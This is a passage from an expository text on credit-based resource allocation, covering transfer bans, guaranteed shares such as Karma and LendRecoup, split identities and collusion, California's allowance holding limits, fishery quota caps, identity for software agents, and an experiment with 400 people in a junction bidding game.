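Their equilibrium model assumes the pool pays out immediately after every round, but they also describe two slower schedules. The system can wait until the pool contains one credit per agent, which keeps at most about a tenth of the supply out of use if the average balance is 10. It can also pay out at midnight, but if each car has ten contests a day and pays an average of 1 credit per contest, all the credits would be in the pool by evening and the last drivers of the day would have nothing to bid. Daily payouts work better when agents spend only a small part of their balances each day, as the food banks do.

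In the junction game, agents could tax balances without central control by paying the tax to each other. Whenever two agents meet, each calculates the tax it owes and gives it to the other. With the progressive tax above, an agent with 20 credits pays 2 and an agent with 10 pays 0.5, so 1.5 credits move from the richer to the poorer. Because agents meet at random, each one receives the population's average tax over many encounters, as it would from a pool. The amount received at each encounter would vary more, and the system would have to round off fractions.

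This arrangement removes the pool, but it still requires trust. Balances in the junction game are private, and a rich agent would have an incentive to understate its own. A central ledger or a tamper-proof record in each car would have to confirm the car's balance.

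## Bans on transfer and guaranteed shares

Caps, decay and taxes all change how many credits agents hold. A designer can also limit how agents use credits without changing their balances. A ban on transfer stops agents from trading credits for money, and a guaranteed share sets aside part of the resource that agents cannot claim with credits, however many they hold.

### Keeping money out

Elokda and colleagues describe karma as "non-tradable credits". Credits still move between agents when one uses them to get priority, but nobody can buy or sell them for money, so an agent's wealth outside the system doesn't help it bid.

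Suppose the five labs that share the microscope start with 200 credits each for 1,000 rounds, and lab A has a large grant. If A buys 100 credits from each of the others, it holds 600 and they hold 100 each, which is the unequal division used earlier. With the bidding strategy described there, each seller could count on about 111 of its best rounds before the sale and about 53 after it.

The sellers agreed to this, but a lab that refuses to sell may also lose rounds. It keeps its 200 credits and can still secure 111 rounds, because that number depends only on its share of the credits. But it may lose some of the rounds it was winning beyond those 111, since A can now outbid it more often.

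The case for a ban is stronger when the operator sells credits. If A buys 1,000 new credits from the operator, it holds 1,200 of 2,000, and every other lab's share falls from 20 to 10 percent. Each of those labs can then secure only about 53 rounds, although it sold nothing and had no say in the sale.

A ban prevents some useful sales. Suppose lab B has nearly finished its project and would accept $20 each for 100 credits, while A would pay up to $60 each. A sale at $40 would leave each of them $2,000 better off. The loss is smaller in a long-running system, where B can keep its credits for the next project, than in one where they expire at the end of a budget period. A strict ban also stops B from giving credits to a colleague in an emergency. If the designer makes an exception for gifts, sellers can disguise sales as gifts.

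### Informal sales

Agents can also sell what the credits buy. If lab B wins a night on the microscope and lets lab A use it for $500, A has bought priority with money without receiving any of B's credits. To prevent this, the operator has to ensure that only the winner of each round uses what it won. This is easy at a road junction but hard with a microscope if nobody checks whose samples are under it. A could also pay B not to bid.

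Under pay-to-peer, agents can transfer credits through the system's own rules. For example, B bids 100 for a round it doesn't need, A bids nothing and receives the 100 credits for giving way, and A later pays B in cash. Random pairing makes this impractical in the junction game, because in a population of 200, B meets A in only one of every 199 contests on average. Pay-to-pool makes it unattractive, because with five labs A would receive only 20 of the 100 credits. Agents can also rent out whole accounts, as discussed under split identities.

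### Yearn Finance's voting tokens

*Agent-based Model of Initial Token Allocations* (Delgado Fernandez, Barbereau and Papageorgiou, 2024) uses a simulation of Yearn Finance, a financial project on the Ethereum blockchain, to study whether trade alone concentrates holdings when everyone starts out equal. Yearn Finance's tokens give their holders votes on changes to the project and trade freely for money. They don't buy priority, but anyone who holds most of them can control the project.

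Yearn's developer, Andre Cronje, launched the tokens in July 2020 without reserving any for insiders. Users earned them in proportion to the money they put into three pools. About a year later, 2 percent of holders had 90 percent of the tokens.

The simulation begins on day 45, by which time users had claimed the initial tokens, and runs for 347 days. On average, a buyer spends half its money and a seller offers half its tokens, both at the token's historical price. Seventy percent of agents trade at random, with an even chance of trading each day. The other 30 percent also consider market sentiment and their own wealth. About 117 new agents arrive each day with money but no tokens.

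Delgado Fernandez and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the tokens at the start. They also varied how often the 30 percent traded, from 77 percent of days to 15 percent. The table shows what percentage of agents held 90 percent of the tokens at the end, in the first round of simulations.

| Division at the start | Frequent trade | Medium | Infrequent trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Yearn's real launch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
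| Equal amounts | 10.8% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Random amounts | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.8% |

After an equal start, tokens were still more widely spread than in the other cases, but concentration kept rising when the researchers extended the run by 153 days. In the worst case, the Gini coefficient trended upward by about 0.04 every 100 days. The researchers conclude that tradability causes the concentration, though elsewhere in the paper they say only that it appears to be one of the causes. They suggest "soulbound" tokens, which stay with the account that first receives them.

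I find the evidence for this conclusion weak, because trade was allowed in every run. Much of the inequality would arise without trade, since new agents arrive with no tokens. The paper's figures imply that the simulation started with roughly 8,500 agents and ended with about 49,000. If the original agents had started with equal shares and never traded, they would still hold every token, so about 16 percent of the final population would hold 90 percent of the tokens. With trade, about 11 percent held that share.

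Varying the trading rate doesn't answer the question either. Most agents kept trading at the same rate, so the proportion who wanted to trade on an average day fell only from 58 to 40 percent.

The simulated agents also had very unequal amounts of money. The richest tenth held about two thirds of it, with at least $400,000 each, while the rest averaged $40,000. The results therefore fit the argument that trade lets outside wealth into a system. Testing whether trade concentrates tokens without unequal wealth would take a run in which every agent has the same amount of money.

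The model reproduced the real Gini coefficient to within about 1 percent but missed a second measure of concentration by about 20 percent. A 2022 preprint by Delgado Fernandez and colleagues contains the same simulated figures, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Permeability

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how far to separate money from markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They call these linked markets a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy can affect each other. In a fully permeable one that nobody designed, AI agents would be taking part in the human economy. A fully sealed one would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and businesses outside.

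Giving AI agents their own currency would make the sandbox less permeable. This is mainly meant to contain instability, since agents may trade too fast for people to step in. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. They also suggest that several specialized currencies could keep trouble in one market from spreading to others.

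They leave open whether agents could exchange such a currency for ordinary money, but say that exchange would need regulation and perhaps human oversight. They also discuss a proposal to ban the exchange of local community currencies or cap it at a low level. A cap would also work in a credit system. If each lab could buy at most 20 credits from the others, lab A would hold no more than 220 of the 1,000, however much grant money it had.

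Many separate decisions determine the permeability of the whole economy, so no single party can set it. An operator can ban exchange in its own market, but Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy to emerge if the parties don't coordinate.

One of their scenarios closely resembles karma. Two AI assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in exchange for the agents' currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user.

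One proposal would allocate shared resources, such as computing power and high-priority slots, through auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Every user would receive the same initial amount of currency, and AI agents would bid on the users' behalf. Because the currency would go to users rather than agents, running more agents wouldn't entitle anyone to more of it. The auctions aim to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If all users have equal budgets and face the same prices, the auction passes because each user could have bought what any other did.

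Even when users receive equal credits, one may end up worse off because their assistants differ in skill. Suppose two users receive 100 credits each, and their assistants buy identical computing slots, one for 40 credits and the other for 60. The user who paid 60 has the same slot but 20 fewer credits left, and would rather have what the other user has. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources. They also note that people who have no AI agent, or don't want one in these markets, would need some other protection.

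Tomašev and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, and they recommend trying such economies in supervised pilot programs first. Equal endowments also don't keep balances equal over time. The proposal assumes that the system issues new credits from time to time, so later balances depend heavily on whether old credits carry over. If users receive 100 credits per period and can keep what they don't spend, someone who saves everything will have 1,000 at the start of the tenth period.

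### A guaranteed part of each share

A ban on buying credits has no effect on an agent that builds up a large balance inside the system, but a guaranteed share limits that agent because the other agents receive part of the resource on demand, whatever the balances are.

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) starts from max-min fairness, a common way of dividing computing resources. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving any user more than they asked for. If the system applies this rule to each round separately, a user that has given up its share for weeks gets no preference when it needs more. Over time, some users can receive many times as much as others with the same average demand.

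Their Karma scheduler keeps a record of past use. Let $f$ be an agent's fair share of the resource in each round, and let $\alpha$ be a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. As Zahedi and Freeman summarize it, a round works like this:

1. Each agent receives what it asks for, up to $\alpha f$.
2. The rest of the resource goes into a pool, along with any guaranteed amounts that agents don't want.
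3. Agents that want more draw on the pool, and those that have received the least so far come first.
4. Agents gain credits when others borrow what they donated, and lose credits when they borrow.

An agent that wants $d$ units therefore gets at least $\min(d,\alpha f)$, however much it has used before. This is never less than $\alpha\min(d,f)$, a fraction $\alpha$ of what it could use from a fixed fair share. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) adds the same guarantee to a similar rule.

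The guarantee also limits how much one agent can take. If $n$ agents have equal fair shares and all the others claim their guaranteed amounts, one agent can get at most

$$1-\alpha\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

of the resource in that round. With five agents, this is everything when $\alpha=0$, 60 percent when $\alpha=0.5$ and 20 percent when $\alpha=1$. Its balance makes no difference to this limit.

However, a larger guarantee makes it harder for agents to recover what they lent. In Zahedi and Freeman's earlier example, after two rounds, agents 1 and 2 have each received three units and agent 3 has received none. The table shows how Karma's rule applies to the third round, when agent 3 wants six units and only three are available.

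| Guaranteed fraction $\alpha$ | Units in round 3 (agents 1, 2, 3) | Total units (agents 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 |

With $\alpha=0$, agent 3 recovers everything, but agents 1 and 2 get nothing in a round when they both want two units. With $\alpha=1$, every agent gets something, but agent 3 does no better than under a rule with no memory. Vuppalapati and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$ in their experiments but, according to Zahedi and Freeman, proved theoretical guarantees only for $\alpha=0$.

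This kind of guarantee suits resources that agents can divide, such as chips or bandwidth. It doesn't suit a microscope, because five labs can't each use a tenth of it at once. The designer could reserve whole rounds for each lab, but a lab may need the microscope in other rounds. The bidding strategies described earlier secure a minimum without reservations.

### Credit fairness

An agent can also lose by joining Karma. Suppose three agents contribute one unit per round and $\alpha=0$. In round 1, agent 1 wants one unit and the others want nothing. In round 2, all three want three units each. Karma counts the unit agent 1 used in round 1 against it, even though agent 1 contributed a unit that round, so agent 1 now gets a third of a unit and the others get one and a third each. Agent 1 ends up with one and a third units in total, but it would have had two if it had stayed out and used its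 own contribution.

Zahedi and Freeman define credit fairness to rule this out. Agents don't bid their credits in this model. A positive balance is a claim on resources in later rounds, and a negative balance is a debt. A rule is credit fair if it is possible to keep balances, starting from zero, that always meet five conditions:

1. An agent that uses less than its contribution never loses credits, and gains at most one for each unit it didn't use. An agent that uses more never gains credits, and loses at most one for each extra unit.
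2. If the other agents together use more than they contributed, the agent whose resources they are using gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
3. The total number of credits never increases.
4. An agent without debts gets at least its own contribution if it wants that much. A debt reduces this guarantee by the amount owed.
5. No agent gets more than its contribution plus its balance while another agent has less than both what it wants and its own contribution plus balance.

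The fourth condition guarantees each agent a share that depends only on its own debts. No matter how many credits other agents have saved, they can't push a debt-free agent's share below what that agent contributed.

Zahedi and Freeman's own mechanism, LendRecoup, meets all five conditions. When there isn't enough for everyone, each agent can claim up to its contribution plus its balance, or nothing if that sum is negative. If the claims exceed the supply, agents without debts still get at least their contributions, or all they want if that is less. Anything left over goes to the agents that have received the least relative to their contributions. Each agent then gains a credit for every unit it lent and loses one for every unit it borrowed. In the two-round example, agent 1 borrows nothing in round 1, so it gets its full unit in round 2.

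A simulation compared LendRecoup with other rules, using records of computing jobs from a Google cluster in May 2011. It ran for 500 rounds with 50 agents, each of which contributed an amount equal to its average demand. No agent received less under LendRecoup than it would have from its own contributions alone. Under Karma with $\alpha=0.5$, about 36 percent of agents did, though the worst loss was typically only about 4 percent.

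Karma did better on another measure of fairness. On average, the agent with the lowest use relative to its contribution got 39 percent as much as the agent with the highest, compared with 26 percent under LendRecoup and 8 percent under max-min fairness without memory. Total use was the same in each case, because none of these rules leaves a resource idle while an agent wants it.

### Lending to create a debt

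Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be credit fair, efficient and strategyproof. A rule is anonymous if it ignores agents' names, efficient if no unit goes to waste while somebody wants it, and strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting what it wants. Whether a rule that isn't anonymous could have the other three properties is still unknown.

A rule can satisfy any two of efficiency, strategyproofness and credit fairness. Max-min fairness without memory is efficient and strategyproof. A rule that gives every agent exactly its own contribution each round is strategyproof and credit fair. LendRecoup is efficient and credit fair.

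The proof uses three agents that each contribute one unit per round for five rounds. In the last column, agent 1 claims to want nothing in round 1, although it wants one unit.

| Round | Units wanted (agents 1, 2, 3) | Units received if all are honest | Units received if agent 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
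| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Total | 6, 7, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 |

When everyone is honest, agent 2 borrows one unit in round 1 and repays it in round 2, when it wants nothing. It owes nothing in round 5, so it gets its own unit even though agent 1 has two credits and wants everything.

If agent 1 lies, agent 2 borrows two units in round 1 and has repaid only one of them by round 5. The remaining debt cancels agent 2's guarantee, so agent 1 takes all three units in round 5. Agent 1 gives up one unit at the start, gains half a unit in round 2 and a whole unit in round 5, and finishes half a unit ahead. Agent 2's total is unchanged, but it gets nothing in round 5, which could be serious if its need was urgent.

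To plan this, agent 1 must know quite accurately what everyone will want several rounds ahead. A simpler kind of lie doesn't work under LendRecoup, because an agent that has been honest so far can't increase the number of useful units it gets in the current round by misreporting what it wants.

Even if everyone is honest, an agent that contributes one unit per round and owes ten may get nothing for ten rounds of shortage. A designer could let every debtor keep half its contribution, so that repayment takes twenty rounds. The rule would no longer be credit fair, since debtors would receive units while their creditors were still waiting. I would accept that if going without the resource does lasting harm, as it would for a lab with living samples.

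Whichever guarantee the designer chooses needs its own ban on transfer, like the inalienable right in Myerson's model. Otherwise, one lab could buy up the others' guaranteed time years in advance. Labs can still safely lend unused units through the pool, because the guarantee applies again in the next round, minus any debts.

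## Split identities, common ownership and collusion

A guaranteed share protects the other agents only if nobody can claim it several times. Suppose five labs share a computing cluster, and each is guaranteed half of an equal share on demand, or 10 percent of the cluster. If lab A registers as six labs, there are ten accounts, each guaranteed 5 percent. Lab A can then claim 30 percent, and the other labs' guarantees have halved.

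An agent that operates several accounts has a split identity, and computer scientists call its extra accounts Sybils. Caps, taxes and dividends usually apply to accounts, but control lies with whoever decides how to spend the credits. These remedies therefore depend on knowing which accounts are controlled by the same party.

### The gain from splitting

The table shows how five rules treat an agent with 100 credits if it keeps them in one account or divides them among ten.

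| Rule | One account of 100 | Ten accounts of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 0.005 × balance² | pays 50 | pays 5 |
| Tax of 10% on the part above 10 credits | pays 9 | pays 0 |
| Tax of 10% on the whole balance | pays 10 | pays 10 |
| Cap of 40 credits per account | keeps 40 | keeps 100, with room for 300 more |
| Dividend of 2.5 credits per account | receives 2.5 | receives 25 |

Under the progressive tax from the junction game, dividing a balance among $m$ equal accounts divides the bill by $m$. Only the flat tax collects the same amount either way. For a tax $T$ to be neutral, it must satisfy

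$$T(x+y)=T(x)+T(y)$$

for all balances $x$ and $y$, and no tax that rises with the balance does this except a fixed percentage. Decay of the whole balance is neutral for the same reason.

A flat tax can still reward splitting if the system divides the proceeds by account. In the earlier example with 200 agents, a 1 percent tax held a hoarder to about 5 percent of all credits when the system divided both payments and tax revenue equally. If the hoarder opens nine more accounts, it collects ten dividends per round, and its long-run share rises to about 36 percent.

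Charging a fee for each account discourages splitting, but the fee takes a larger share of small holders' credits. If every account pays a fee of $F$ credits per round on top of the progressive tax, an agent with 100 credits split equally among $m$ accounts pays $50/m+mF$. With a fee of 0.5, its best choice is ten accounts, which cost 10 credits in total, compared with 50.5 for one account. The fee would have to be 25 for one account to cost no more than two, and an ordinary agent with 10 credits couldn't pay that.

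Splitting disadvantages an agent that needs to make large bids, because an agent with ten accounts of 10 credits each can't bid 50 unless it can transfer credits between them. In the junction game, each account would also need its own car.

A cap on bids removes much of this disadvantage and makes extra accounts useful for winning ties. When everyone knew which 100 rounds lab B needed, a bid cap of 2 let B win about 48 of them through coin tosses to break ties. If lab A enters nine accounts in each of those rounds, B wins only about 10. Limiting each user to one outstanding bid, as Ng and colleagues suggested for Mirage, also fails if users can have several accounts.

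### Extra accounts in scrip systems

In a scrip system, an agent benefits from extra accounts even if new accounts start with no credits. The system picks a worker at random from the volunteers, so an agent with two accounts is twice as likely to get a job and earn a credit.

Kash and colleagues calculate what this is worth. Let $R$ be an agent's chance of earning a credit when it volunteers, divided by its chance of spending one when it has credits. If it stops volunteering at $k$ credits, the fraction of its requests that it can pay for is

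$$\frac{R-R^{k+1}}{1-R^{k+1}},$$

which becomes the earlier $k/(k+1)$ when $R=1$. The table applies the formula to agents that stop at 10 credits when the average balance is 5. An agent with as many accounts as everyone else then has $R=1$.

| Accounts the agent operates | Requests it can pay for if everyone else has one account | Requests it can pay for if everyone else has two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
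| 2 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A second account raises the share of requests an agent can pay for by 9 percentage points when no other agent has one, but by 41 points when all the others do. Each agent that splits therefore gives the others more reason to split. Once all agents have two accounts, they can pay for 91 percent of their requests, the same as when each had one.

Kash and colleagues conclude that requiring a modest fee or amount of work for each account will deter most agents from splitting their identities, provided the designer imposes it before splitting becomes common. They mention Credence, a system that requires agents to solve a cryptographic puzzle for each new identity before it can join. Agents make the same calculation about anything else that makes them more likely to get work. For example, if users choose workers by advertised connection speed and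 nobody can check the claims, agents have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### When splitting helps others

Agents with one account sometimes benefit when others open several. An agent with many accounts earns credits so quickly that it soon stops volunteering, which leaves more paid jobs for everyone else. It can also nearly always pay, so it offers more jobs.

In an example from Kash and colleagues with an average of 4 credits per agent, total welfare rises if a fifth of the agents each open at least two extra accounts. But the remaining agents are worse off unless the splitters each open at least eight. The benefit disappears when too many agents split, because they compete with each other for work.

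Splitting can also cause a monetary crash. If a fifth of the agents open one extra account each, the system in the same example crashes at an average of 9.5 credits per agent, a supply it could otherwise support. A designer who mistakes extra accounts for new members and issues credits for them makes a crash more likely.

These benefits are little reason to tolerate splitting. Kash and colleagues prove that if all agents have the same needs and costs, a designer can do better by banning extra accounts and adjusting the supply of credits.

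### Collusion

Separate agents can also act as one by pooling their credits. In a scrip system this usually does no harm, and Kash and colleagues recommend encouraging it. If two agents each stop working when they have 4 credits, and earn as often as they spend, each misses 20 percent of its requests for lack of credits. If they share one balance and stop when it reaches 7, they miss 12.5 percent. They also work less often than they would apart, so other agents find it easier to earn.

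Larger groups do more jobs for their own members, so fewer paid requests reach outsiders. Outsiders still tend to be better off than without the group, because its members compete less for work. These results assume that members volunteer only for jobs they can do themselves. If they can pass jobs to each other, as they might with a computation, each member acts as an extra account for the rest.

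Kash and colleagues suggest that loans could provide much of the same benefit, since an agent with no credits could still make a request. But a borrower might abandon its account and return under a new name, which they call whitewashing. Zahedi and Freeman's lending rule has the same weakness, because an agent that owes ten units could close its account, take its contribution to a new one and owe nothing.

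Collusion is more dangerous in an auction, where a group can outbid others. Suppose labs A and C want the same 100 rounds on the microscope and would normally bid each other up to 5 credits per round. If they agree to take turns and nobody else bids, they can pay 1 credit per round and save 400 credits. At 2 credits per round, those savings are enough to block lab B from another 200 rounds.

Checking identities wouldn't reveal this agreement, because A and C really are separate labs. If the conditions for the bidding strategy described earlier hold, that strategy is lab B's best protection, because it works against all the others combined.

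### California's holding limit

Financial regulators have to deal with both split holdings and coordination between firms. California's program to reduce greenhouse gas emissions uses tradable allowances, each permitting the release of one metric ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Companies buy these allowances with money, unlike priority credits, but a company could likewise evade a limit on them by spreading them across subsidiaries.

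The California Air Resources Board (CARB) limits how many allowances one holder can have at any time. For allowances that are already valid, the limit is

$$0.1\times\text{Base}+0.025\times(\text{Annual Allowance Budget}-\text{Base}).$$

CARB's *Final Regulation Order* sets the base at 25 million tons. The annual budget is the number of allowances issued for the year, including those of any linked program outside California. With a budget of 225 million allowances, the limit is 7.5 million, or 3.3 percent of the budget. With a budget of 125 million, it is 5 million, or 4 percent. The limit therefore becomes a slightly larger share of the budget as the budget shrinks.

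Without rules on common ownership, a parent company with ten subsidiaries could hold 75 million allowances, a third of the larger budget. CARB treats two companies as one holder if one owns or controls more than 50 percent of the other, directly or through a chain of companies, or if the same parent controls both. The tests include shares, voting power, and common owners, directors or officers. The ten subsidiaries can have separate accounts, but they have to divide a single limit.

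Companies must also disclose ownership links of more than 20 and up to 50 percent, but links of this size don't make them share a limit. An investor with exactly half the shares in each of ten companies might face ten separate limits, unless one of the other tests connects the companies. Lowering the threshold would make these companies share one limit, but it would also group companies that their shared owner can't direct.

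CARB exempts allowances that a company needs to cover its own emissions, up to an amount based on its emissions reports. To qualify, the company must put the allowances in an account it can't withdraw them from. Participants with no emissions to cover don't get this exemption.

A credit system could copy this rule by exempting credits that an agent has irrevocably committed to a particular use. A lab could then save for a long experiment without gaining the power to outbid others for everything else. The operator would need to check that the experiment was real.

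### Shared advisers and borrowed accounts

CARB's board approved amendments in May 2026, and CARB's *Submission of Proposed Cap-and-Invest Regulation Amendments* (2026) announced that the agency would send them to the state's Office of Administrative Law on July 14. Besides companies linked by ownership, the amended text in CARB's order groups those that hire the same registered commodity trading adviser and those that share anyone with access to their current or expected holdings.

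Shared consultants can be exempt only if they have no authority over the companies' holdings and no access to the allowance tracking system. In many cases, each company must also certify that the consultant will not pass its information to others. CCCA (2026), which has commented on the program since 2023, supported the amendments overall but asked CARB to refine the new triggers for grouping companies.

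If a rule of this kind were applied strictly to the microscope, two labs would have to share one cap because the same technician could see both their booking plans. The technician could help them coordinate, but grouping the labs would penalize them even if that never happened. An exemption is reasonable if the technician has no say in either lab's bids, but it is hard to verify that the technician never tells one lab what the other is planning.

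CARB also prohibits a company from holding allowances for an unaffiliated one or letting an outsider decide what to do with its allowances. A similar rule would cover agents that rent accounts from others, which a register of owners alone might miss. To make collusion harder, CARB bars participants from telling most outsiders how they plan to bid, or even whether they will take part in an auction.

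### Ownership caps in fisheries

Many fisheries divide the permitted catch into quotas that companies can own, sell or lease. Some limit how much quota one entity may hold, a limit that the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' *Fair Shares* (2026) calls an "excessive share cap". According to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, Canada sets such limits separately for each fishery, and no inshore fisher may hold more than one license per species.

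A Danish case shows how owners can evade a cap. FiskerForum's *Contrasting attitudes to quota ownership limits* reports that a court fined vessel owner Henning Kjeldsen and his companies the equivalent of about €37 million for offenses involving front companies. They also had to give up fishing rights. Denmark's limits apply to linked entities as well as individual companies, so registering quota under another company's name didn't make the arrangement legal.

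In the same article, Sigurjón Thórðarson, a former member of Iceland's parliament, accuses Iceland of tolerating similar arrangements. He cites a large operator that got below the threshold by transferring quota to another company with the same majority owner. This is a critic's account, but the Icelandic government has acknowledged a problem with oversight. FiskerForum reports that the fisheries minister asked for closer monitoring of linked companies, partly because of a 2018 report by the national audit office.

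Leasing can give a company control over fish caught under other people's quota. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness from the seafood business Skipper Otto described Canadian families who own too little quota to make a living. They lease more from a company, often on the condition that they also sell it the fish from their own quota, at the company's price.

For example, a company might own quota for 100 tons and lease 10 tons to each of ten families, who own 20 tons each. It would then control the sale of 300 tons, but a cap on ownership would count only 100. In a credit system, a lab could do the same by lending credits to others on the condition that they bid as it tells them to. To prevent this, a cap has to count all the credits whose use an agent can direct, whoever owns them.

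Regulators can't apply such a cap if they don't know who has control. A fisher quoted on openparliament.ca said that most of the time they don't know whose license or quota they are fishing, because it comes from a pool that various buyers control. Open Ownership's *Using beneficial ownership information in fisheries governance* finds that it is still largely unclear who owns and controls fishing quotas. It also warns that people banned from holding a license can form a new company and apply again unless officials check who is behind it.

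### Measuring concentration among linked companies

Measured concentration also depends on which companies are grouped together. One common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all market shares. A market of ten companies with 10 percent each has an index of $10\times10^2=1{,}000$. If five of them turn out to have the same owner and are counted as one, the index is $50^2+5\times10^2=3{,}000$, although nobody has bought or sold anything.

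Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle, in *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, used this index and others to study 18 species, and counted companies with common directors as one. They note that quota ownership and catches in New Zealand gradually became more concentrated once quotas could be traded, especially in deepwater fishing. We can't tell from this trend how well caps work, because we don't know how concentrated ownership would have become without them. A better test would compare similar fisheries with and without caps, and group linked companies the same way in both.

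A cap is also easier to agree on before anyone exceeds it. In New England, the regional fishery council set out to limit consolidation only after studying the first full year of a new quota system for cod and other groundfish. According to FiskerForum's *Consolidation remedies says fish panel*, the council wasn't sure what would work, and some representatives of large offshore boats warned against redistributing what owners already had.

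### Identity for software agents

A fishing company that wants ten accounts has to set up ten companies or find ten willing partners, but anyone can copy a software agent in moments, and each copy can hold a balance and place bids. Computational puzzles like Credence's may not deter this copying, since the companies that run the most agents also tend to have the most computing power.

The simplest solution is to give credits to users rather than agents, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. All of a user's agents would then draw on one balance, with one cap and one dividend. CARB similarly lets a company appoint up to five representatives to act on one account.

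Registration would then have to establish four things:

1. A particular person or organization owns the balance and is responsible for the agents' bids.
2. That owner doesn't already have an account under another name.
3. The operator knows about anyone who controls several owners.
4. The agents act for the registered owner and not for somebody who has rented the account.

A digital signature can show which account sent a bid, but not whose instructions the agent was following. The operator would therefore need a rule like CARB's against borrowed accounts, and some way to investigate suspicious bidding.

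Agents that belong to different people but run on the same model are a harder case. If the operator treated the model as a shared adviser, all its users would have to share a single cap, which would be absurd for a popular product. CARB's exemptions suggest a test based on information and authority instead. Two agents should count as one holder if they share private information about their owners' plans or take instructions from the same party, but not merely because they run the same software. This test would miss identical agents that coordinate without communicating. A limit on how much of the resource any group of accounts can take would still help if the operator noticed the coordination.

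### The cost in privacy

CARB's rules show how much information strict identification can require. People who want access to the allowance tracking system may register only once. They must provide their name, home address, date of birth, photo identification and usually a statement from a US bank account. They must also disclose any felony convictions from the past five years and have a notary certify one of the documents.

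Such requirements would exclude people without a bank account or official papers. They would also be more intrusive in a credit system for everyday resources, because bids reveal when somebody is in a hurry. A record linking road bids to names could show when a person rushes to a hospital or is late for work.

The operator doesn't need to hold all this information itself. CARB lets a company that must cover its own emissions keep its representatives' documents if a director or officer confirms the representatives' identities and the agency can inspect the documents later. A credit system could ask a trusted organization to check each applicant and report only that the person is real and has no other account.

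That organization still has to recognize a person who applies twice. It could give each person a different code for each credit system, but always the same code within one system. A second application for road credits would then produce a code that the road operator already had, but the road operator and the operator of a computing cluster couldn't combine their records by comparing codes. The organization itself could still link each person's codes unless its method prevented this, so people would have to trust it or have some way to check.

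The amount of identification that is justified depends on what someone could gain from an extra account. For five labs that share a microscope, the department's list of lab heads is probably enough. A system that allocates a city's road space to anonymous software agents would need much stronger checks and would collect much more sensitive information.

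## Experiments with people, robots and AI agents

A designer can know who owns an account without knowing how the owner will use it. The equilibrium predictions for the junction game assume that agents know what a credit will be worth later and bid accordingly. Real participants may bid too much, save too much or stop paying attention, and any of these can change who ends up with the credits.

### Four hundred people in the junction game

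Elokda and colleagues tested the junction game on people in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, the study that contains the three-car example. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and put them in 20 groups of 20. Each group played 50 rounds after five practice rounds. The software gave participants ten seconds for each bid, awarded winners points equal to their urgency and redistributed the credits by pay-to-pool. Participants started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. Their pay depended on their final score and averaged $9.61.

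The researchers varied the distribution of urgency and the bids allowed. In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the average was 3 in both cases. Some groups could bid any amount up to their balance, while others could bid either half their balance or nothing.

If coin tosses had settled every contest, participants would have scored half of their total urgency on average. The table shows how much better the groups did. The highest possible gain is the average gain if the more urgent participant always won. With urgencies of 1 and 5, for example, at least one of the two participants has urgency 5 in three quarters of contests. If the more urgent participant always won, the winner's urgency would average 4 instead of 3, a gain of 33 percent.

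| Urgency | Bids allowed | Highest possible gain | Average gain, everyone | Average gain without dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | nothing or half | 33% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 1 or 5 | any amount | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| 1 or 9 | nothing or half | 50% | 10.7% | 15.5% |
| 1 or 9 | any amount | 50% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than coin tosses, but they achieved only about 15 to 21 percent of the possible gain. In equilibrium, they would have achieved nearly all of it. The simpler bidding rule did about as well as the full range of bids.

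The last column leaves out 23 people who stopped responding during the game. The software bid 0 for them from then on, so they lost almost every contest, which inflated the results of those who stayed. An average group had just over one dropout. If that person was absent throughout, everyone else would score about 6 percent more than with coin tosses just by winning the contests against them. The column that includes everyone is therefore the better measure of whether credits went to urgent needs.

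### Who gained and who lost

Elokda and colleagues report that 90 percent of participants did better than under random allocation. The researchers sorted participants by gain, divided them into tenths and compared each tenth with the same-ranked tenth in simulated games with coin tosses.

The lowest tenth did worse with credits, scoring 52 percent below half of their total urgency, compared with 34 percent under coin tosses. Dropouts accounted for most of the difference. Without them, the lowest tenth scored 30 percent below, too close to the coin-toss result to count as a real difference. The second and third tenths scored higher with credits than with coin tosses. The second tenth was 13 percent below with credits and 20 percent below with coin tosses, and the third was 2 percent below with credits and 13 percent below with coin tosses.

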